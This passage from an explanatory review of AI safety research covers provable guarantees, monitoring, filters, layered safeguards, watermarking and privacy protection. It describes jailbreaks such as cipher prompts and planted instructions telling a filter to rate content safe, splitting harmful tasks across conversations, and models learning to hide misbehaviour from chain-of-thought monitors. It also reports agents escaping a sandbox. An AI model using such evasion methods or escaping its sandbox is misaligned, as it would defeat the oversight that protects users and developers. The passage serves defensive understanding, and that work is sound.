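But the proof would be only as good as the specification and the world model. If the world model left out a corroded valve, the proof would not apply to the real plant. The approach looks less promising for chatbots than for machines with a few well-understood dangers, because a chatbot's developer would need to define harm precisely and predict what readers will do with an answer. Researchers do not yet know how to specify abstract human values well enough to train a model on them. The 2025 report concludes that nobody has demonstrated a practically useful, provable guarantee for general-purpose AI, and that building systems with such guarantees would require significant technical advances and perhaps a different kind of model.

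### Dobbe's objection

A week after the 2025 report came out, Dobbe (2025) argued in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* that the report had mistaken reliability for safety. A component is reliable if it does what it should, but Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, holds that safety is a property of the whole sociotechnical system, which includes the people, organisations and rules around the technology.

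On this view, a reliable component does not make a system safe. A facial recognition program that works perfectly can help a government persecute a minority. A system can also be safe when some of its components are unreliable. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aviation copes because forecasters update them with live measurements and pilots train for sudden changes.

Dobbe objects that the report defines a system as ending at the user interface and defines safety mainly in terms of harmful outputs, which draws attention away from measures such as staff training, working procedures and bans. He calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron and suggests that many safety-critical settings would do better with simpler models.

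The 2025 report is less narrow than this suggests. It recommends system safety, an approach that "applies both engineering and management principles to identify and control hazards". It also criticises AI's "build-then-test" culture, in which developers mostly assess risks after they finish a design. Engineers in other industries analyse risks earlier and use the results to change the design. Field tests and long-term assessments also cover much more than a model's outputs. Dobbe acknowledges the passage on system safety but notes that it is missing from the executive summary.

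His complaint about emphasis is fair. The report's finding that no method reliably prevents unsafe outputs does not show that every use of AI is unsafe. A hospital might catch a model's errors if doctors with enough time and knowledge check its advice. Casper and Mindermann say that most safety failures stem partly from how organisations identify and handle risks, yet audits of those organisations remain uncommon.

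Dobbe's argument applies less well to a chatbot that anyone can use at home. Nobody has trained its users the way airlines train pilots, and some want to cause harm, so safety depends more on the safeguards on the model and its outputs. Choosing a simpler model for a hospital would not stop someone else from misusing a general-purpose one.

### Validating tests and combining their results

The 2025 report identifies two main evidence gaps in risk assessment. Researchers need to establish whether each layer of testing is valid, reliable and practical, and they need a way to combine the results into something a decision-maker can use. Suppose a model scores well on a virology benchmark, red-teamers get past its refusals once in several hundred attempts, and a small uplift study finds no clear benefit to novices. Researchers have no agreed method for turning these results into the probability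 of an attack.

One option is a safety case, in which a developer sets out the risks, evidence and assumptions behind its claim that a system is safe. Critics could then at least see which assumption the claim depends on most. Casper and Mindermann say that building a safety case requires structured methods of risk analysis, which the nuclear and aviation industries already use but AI developers mostly do not.

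The Singapore Consensus still treats both of the 2025 report's gaps as research priorities. It calls for benchmarks that better predict real-world behaviour, more uplift studies and practical thresholds for unacceptable risk. It puts more weight on tests that still work when a model recognises them, secure access for outside evaluators, and trials in which testers deliberately retrain open-weight models to cause harm. The overlap is not independent confirmation, since Mindermann was scientific lead of the 2025 report, Bengio sat on the steering committee and the agenda draws on the International AI Safety Report. But the agenda's contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba, so these priorities have support at some of the companies whose models need testing.

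In July 2026, Casper and Mindermann warned that better tests of dangerous capabilities might be critical within several months. By December, two models were solving AISI's hardest cyber range every time, so the range could no longer show whether their successors were more likely to succeed at it.

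## Monitoring systems in use and protecting personal data

Tests before release cover only a sample of what people will do with a model, so some failures appear only in use. Developers try to catch these by monitoring the system as it runs and intervening when something looks dangerous. Monitors and interventions are part of the system, so developers can add or update them without changing the model. According to the 2025 report, many of them are simple and work well in typical use, but moderately skilled users can often get around them. These safeguards also require information about users, so they conflict with methods that protect personal data.

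### What monitors check and what happens next

The Second Key Update lists five things a developer can monitor: the user's input, the model's internal activity, its chain of thought (the reasoning some models write out before they answer), its output and the hardware it runs on. Checking more than one of these helps because a request can look harmless when the answer does not.

A model's chain of thought may reveal a harmful plan before the model acts on it. But developers who use a monitor's output to train the model may teach it to misbehave while writing reasoning that looks harmless. Training for human approval can similarly make wrong answers more convincing. According to the 2026 report, monitoring a model's internal activity can be an efficient way to detect deception, but the methods are not yet reliable.

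When a monitor flags something, the developer can record it, block or edit the output, ask a person to review it, close the user's account or shut the system down. *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes interventions proportionate to the concern. Responding harshly to every flag would mostly penalize innocent people, because malicious requests are rare. Suppose 10 requests in a million are malicious, and a monitor catches 99% of them but also flags 1% of harmless requests. It will flag about 10 malicious requests and 10,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests will come from safety researchers, and the 2026 report says such enforcement can hinder their work.

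### Filters and fast updates

The 2026 report rates filters on inputs and outputs as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, although they need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a warning from Weidinger and colleagues that methods for reducing toxic language have biased models' predictions against marginalised groups.

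Developers can update a filter quickly when a new attack appears. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works and is the source of the 2025 report's figure of more than 95% of attacks stopped after a single example. The researchers attacked three models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, with six kinds of jailbreak. For each kind, they took one successful example, asked another language model for 1,000 variations, and trained an input filter on these and on harmless requests.

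The best method cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. In one altered version, the researchers used Morse code after the filter had learned from requests in simple ciphers. The filter blocked only slightly more harmless requests than before.

The method works only if the developer notices the first attack. Peng and colleagues assumed that a check would identify harmful answers after users had received them. That may be good enough against spam or scams, where an attacker needs many successes, but it is much less reassuring when one answer could help someone build a weapon.

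Later tests show that good defences have not spread evenly. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the testing organisation FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for different models and types of risk. Some defences held up well, while others were broken quickly and cheaply. An attacker who fails with one company's model can therefore try another's, and a fast response by the first company helps only if the others also learn of the attack.

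### Human approval and restricted agents

In high-stakes uses, a developer can require a person to approve what an AI system does. The 2025 report compares this to the manual override in a car with an autonomous driving mode. Some developers now ask users to confirm an AI agent's plan before the agent acts, according to Bengio and colleagues.

Human approval is slow and expensive. If an agent takes 200 actions a day and each check takes two minutes, someone has to spend almost seven hours a day checking. Nobody could approve every reply from a chatbot with millions of users. The reviewer may also lack the knowledge to judge an action, or may trust the system more than it deserves, which researchers call automation bias. If reviewers approve nearly everything, their checks add delay and expense but little safety. The 2025 report suggests combining human and automated checks where full human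 review is impractical.

Developers can also limit what an agent can do. In a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, an agent can run code without access to the user's files. This makes mistakes less harmful, but an agent that sends emails or buys things has to affect the outside world. Sandboxes can also fail, as when OpenAI agents escaped a test environment in July 2026. Outside testers found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its internal agents that year.

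### Layers that fail together

Because every safeguard sometimes fails, developers combine several. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the research institute GovAI, covers five current practices. Developers filter the training data and train the model further to make it safer. They also test the model before release and use the results when deciding whether to release it and when designing the other safeguards. Once people are using the model, developers monitor it and control who has access.

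The protection gained from adding layers depends on whether they fail on the same attempts. Suppose a model's trained refusals, an input filter and an output filter each miss 10% of attempts at misuse. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attempts get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If the same attempts defeat all three, 10% get through, the same as with one layer.

Even a small overlap between the layers' failures lets many more attempts through. If 1% of attempts defeat every layer and the other failures are independent, about 1.1% get through, more than ten times as many as if all failures were independent.

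Attackers can create this overlap on purpose. A user who asks for an answer in cipher may get past both the model's refusals and an output filter built for ordinary text. One of the jailbreaks that Peng and colleagues used fills a prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. To get the prompt past the filter as well, they added instructions to each example telling the filter to rate it as safe. Bengio and colleagues also cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated systems with several layers.

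Developers therefore need to test the whole system by attacking it, because multiplying the failure rates of its parts can make it look far safer than it is. They can also choose layers that depend on different things. For example, checking a customer's identity does not depend on how the customer words a prompt.

### Tracing what AI systems produce

Developers can also make AI-generated content easier to trace by adding a watermark, a subtle pattern such as a slight preference for certain words in a text or small changes to the pixels of an image. According to the 2025 report, watermarks allow nearly perfect detection if nobody tampers with them, but simple changes can remove them. The report compares them to fingerprints, which help the police even though criminals can avoid leaving them.

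Provenance records store information about a file's origin alongside its content, and a digital signature can make them very hard to forge. A camera could also mark its photographs as genuine. This helps only if cameras, software and websites support it, and a photograph without a record could still be real.

Where there is no watermark or record, software can try to recognise AI-generated content from its style. These detectors make mistakes, sometimes flagging famous historical documents as AI-generated because models have memorised them. The detectors' accuracy also varies between languages.

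Since the 2025 report, researchers have developed image records that survive compression and some editing. But Bengio and colleagues find that defences lag behind attackers, who can remove or forge these records with fairly simple methods. For images of abuse, Casper and Mindermann say the main barrier is standardisation and adoption, so better watermarks alone would not solve the problem.

Open-weight models are harder to trace because people can run them on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. Bengio and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Developers can embed a pattern in a model's parameters, and researchers are working on ways to tell whether one model is a modified version of another. These methods may help investigators after harm has occurred, but people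 who modify a model can sometimes defeat them.

### Whether warnings help viewers

Once someone has identified a deepfake (a fake video of a real person), a website can warn viewers. According to the 2025 report, warning labels raised people's detection of deepfakes from 10.7% to 21.6%. The research behind the 21.6% figure is weaker evidence for labels than that increase suggests.

In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023) showed 1,093 people in the UK five clips of the actor Tom Cruise. One group saw only real clips. Two other groups saw four real clips and a deepfake, and the researchers warned one of these groups that at least one clip was fake. In the warned group, 21.6% picked out the deepfake and no other clip. The researchers asked the two unwarned groups whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary and, if so, in which clips.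 About a third of each group said yes, although only one group had seen a deepfake. The article does not report a rise from 10.7% to 21.6%.

The warning also applied to the whole set of clips, unlike a label on a particular video. It seems to have made people suspicious of real videos too, since 45% of the warned group picked more than one clip. Among those who picked just one, 39.3% were right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

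A label on a deepfake video would save viewers from guessing whether it is real, but it might not undo the video's effect. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* describes three experiments, with 175, 275 and 223 participants, in which people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to confess to wrongdoing, such as a crime. The video continued to influence people despite warnings that it was fake. Labels can also make AI-generated images seem less credible while hardly changing how willing people say they are to engage with them.

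People still struggle to spot fakes unaided. When the British consumer organisation Which? (2026) showed members of the public real and fake videos, 70% failed to classify them all correctly. The task differed from the one Lewis and colleagues set, so the results do not show whether people have got better or worse at spotting fakes.

### Verification through hardware

Most monitoring depends on developers to do it properly and report the results honestly. A government that wants to check whether a company or another country is complying with an agreement may need other evidence. Researchers are studying whether computer chips could verify when and where someone used them, what kinds of models they ran, or whether a particular model came from a declared training run. They aim to do this without revealing the model or its training data.

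Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, already supports confidential computing, which protects data while the chip processes it. But the 2025 report found that nobody had proved hardware-based monitoring of AI at scale, and that a well-resourced attacker might compromise it and leak sensitive information. Some methods also need specialised hardware. Even reliable verification would leave many risks uncovered, since proof that an approved model ran on a registered chip does not show whether a user asked it for help making a weapon.

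### Personal data in training

The 2025 report divides privacy risks into those from training, from use, and from people who deliberately use AI to violate others' privacy. Training creates risks because models learn from huge collections of text containing personal information, which they sometimes reproduce.

Developers can remove names, identity numbers and similar details from data before training. The 2025 report describes this as feasible and cost-effective but incomplete. Software can search for text that looks like a phone number, but a detailed account of someone's illness may identify them without naming them. Developers can also train on artificial data, but the more closely it resembles the original records, the more it may reveal about those records.

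Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training:

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

*D* and *D*′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's records. *M* is a randomized training method, and *S* is any set of possible results. ε limits how much more likely a result can become because of that person's data, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. The inequality must also hold with the datasets swapped.

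If ε is 2 and δ is small enough to ignore, adding someone's records can make any result at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If a model trained without Anna's records has a one in a million chance of producing her phone number, a model trained with them has a chance of at most about 7.4 in a million. The guarantee does not cover what the model learns about Anna from other people's records.

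To provide this guarantee, developers usually cap the effect of each training example on the model's parameters and then add enough random noise to hide the effect of any one example. The model can still learn a pattern that appears in 10,000 examples, because their effects add up, but the noise hides a fact that appears in only a few, whether it is a private phone number or a useful detail about a rare disease. Stronger privacy therefore usually makes a model less accurate.

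The 2025 report found that such methods could significantly reduce accuracy and were difficult to apply to large models. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy (ε = 2). Google said that models trained this way perform about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. VaultGemma's privacy guarantee also applies to passages of text rather than people, so someone whose details appear in many passages has less protection.

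A less demanding option is to train a model on public data first and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on sensitive records, such as medical files. According to the 2025 report, this may give strong privacy guarantees for those records, but developers had rarely done it. The guarantees don't cover personal information in the public data.

### Personal data in use

People also reveal personal information when they use AI, for example by asking about a medical problem or letting an assistant read their emails. A model that runs on their own phone can answer without sending this information to a company. But phones can run only smaller models, and many assistants still send complex tasks to a data centre.

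Homomorphic encryption would let a company's computers process a request without decrypting it. The user would send an encrypted request and get back an encrypted answer that only the user could read. Researchers have done this with small models, but the extra computation makes it impractical for the largest ones. The 2025 report describes confidential computing on H100 chips as the only approach of this kind that works with large models. It is not a complete solution, because it relies on the chip's security to protect the data instead of keeping the data encrypted throughout.

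### People who use AI to violate privacy

None of these methods stops someone from using AI to invade another person's privacy. A stalker could ask a model to work out where a photograph was taken, or to search leaked databases for details about a victim. The stalker supplies the data, so removing it from the model's training set would not help.

Developers can train models to refuse such requests, and some laws hold offenders responsible. AI can also help programmers find security flaws that leak personal data. But defences against AI can threaten privacy too. If websites can't tell AI agents from people, they may ask everyone for identification. The 2025 report mentions digital credentials that would let users prove they are real people without revealing who they are.

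### Where monitoring and privacy conflict

A company cannot read a conversation to check it for misuse if the model runs entirely on the user's phone or if encryption hides the request. A filter could run on the phone, but the phone's owner might be able to remove it.

Monitoring users for their own benefit raises the same problem. Casper and Mindermann want research on identifying users who may be vulnerable, to help prevent harm to mental health. That could mean analysing some of the most private conversations people have with a chatbot. Human review is even more intrusive. With the error rates in the earlier example, reviewers would read about 1,000 harmless requests for every malicious one.

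Companies can make monitoring less intrusive by deleting records quickly and letting human reviewers see only what an automated monitor has flagged. But the 2026 report describes attackers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking questions and ask them in separate conversations. A company that deletes each conversation as soon as it ends may never connect the questions. Tracing tools create a similar conflict between safety and privacy, since watermarks could identify users and broad tracking of models could expose legitimate research to surveillance.

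Privacy can also conflict with making a model robust. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* quotes a 2021 proof by Ghazi and colleagues that "robust and private learning is harder than robust or private learning alone". The proof does not show how much accuracy or protection a chatbot developer would have to give up, but it means solving each problem separately may not be enough.

### What researchers still need to measure

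According to the 2025 report, no one has a thorough quantitative understanding of how well monitoring works in real use. A company can count the requests its monitors flag but does not know how many harmful ones they miss. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, which found that few systematically check whether their documented controls match real-world outcomes.

It is also unclear how easily determined people can get around monitoring. FAR.AI estimates the cost of finding a jailbreak, a useful measure for comparing models. But the cost depends on the method of attack, and a skilled person might find a cheaper one. Researchers also know little about how well companies can coordinate monitoring when one develops a model, another hosts it and a third builds the product.

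The main unknowns for privacy are how much personal data is in the training sets of general-purpose AI and how likely models are to memorise and reveal it. Researchers can prompt a model to see what it reveals, but a model that does not reveal someone's address when prompted may still have memorised it. Models may also leak information received during use, such as a document a user uploads, and the 2025 report calls for more research on that risk too.
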